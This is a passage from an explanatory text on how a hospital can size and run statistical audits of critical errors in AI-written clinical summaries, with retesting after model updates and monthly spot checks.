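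The hospital therefore has to check 299 summaries and find no critical errors. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number checked, which gives an upper limit of 1% on the critical error rate for 300 summaries. If reviewers find a critical error, the hospital needs a larger sample to support the same limit.

| Critical errors found | Summaries needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
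| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The hospital should choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding summaries until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

A small audit can't show that critical errors are rare. If reviewers check 50 summaries and find no critical errors, the true rate could still be almost 6%. If they find none in 60 summaries from each of five departments, the hospital can be confident about the overall rate for that mix, but the rate in any one department could still be nearly 5%. When reviewers estimate the rate of side-of-body errors, only summaries of cases where the side matters count towards the sample size.

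In a department as busy as the San Francisco emergency department, even a 1% rate can mean well over a hundred critical errors a year. Yet summarising 300 reports without a critical error is a hard test to pass. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about one time in four. A hospital may reasonably accept a higher limit if its doctors' own summaries do no better, but it should say so openly.

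The calculation assumes that reviewers find every critical error. If they find only 80%, the hospital needs 373 clean summaries instead of 299. Two independent reviewers would miss fewer errors, but the review would take more staff time. At ten minutes per record, the time the NYU residents had for reading, 300 records would take one reviewer 50 hours and two reviewers a combined 100 hours.

A hospital should repeat its tests whenever the model version or prompt changes, because the old result may no longer apply. Before an update, Saint-Luc tests the new model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on its own standard tasks. Selected clinicians then try it in practice. The exam questions can reveal a loss of medical knowledge, but a model could answer them perfectly and still write longer summaries or leave out more findings than the previous version.

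Between updates, the hospital could check 25 randomly chosen summaries a month. If the share of summaries with a critical error rose to 5%, each monthly sample would have about a 72% chance of including at least one of them.
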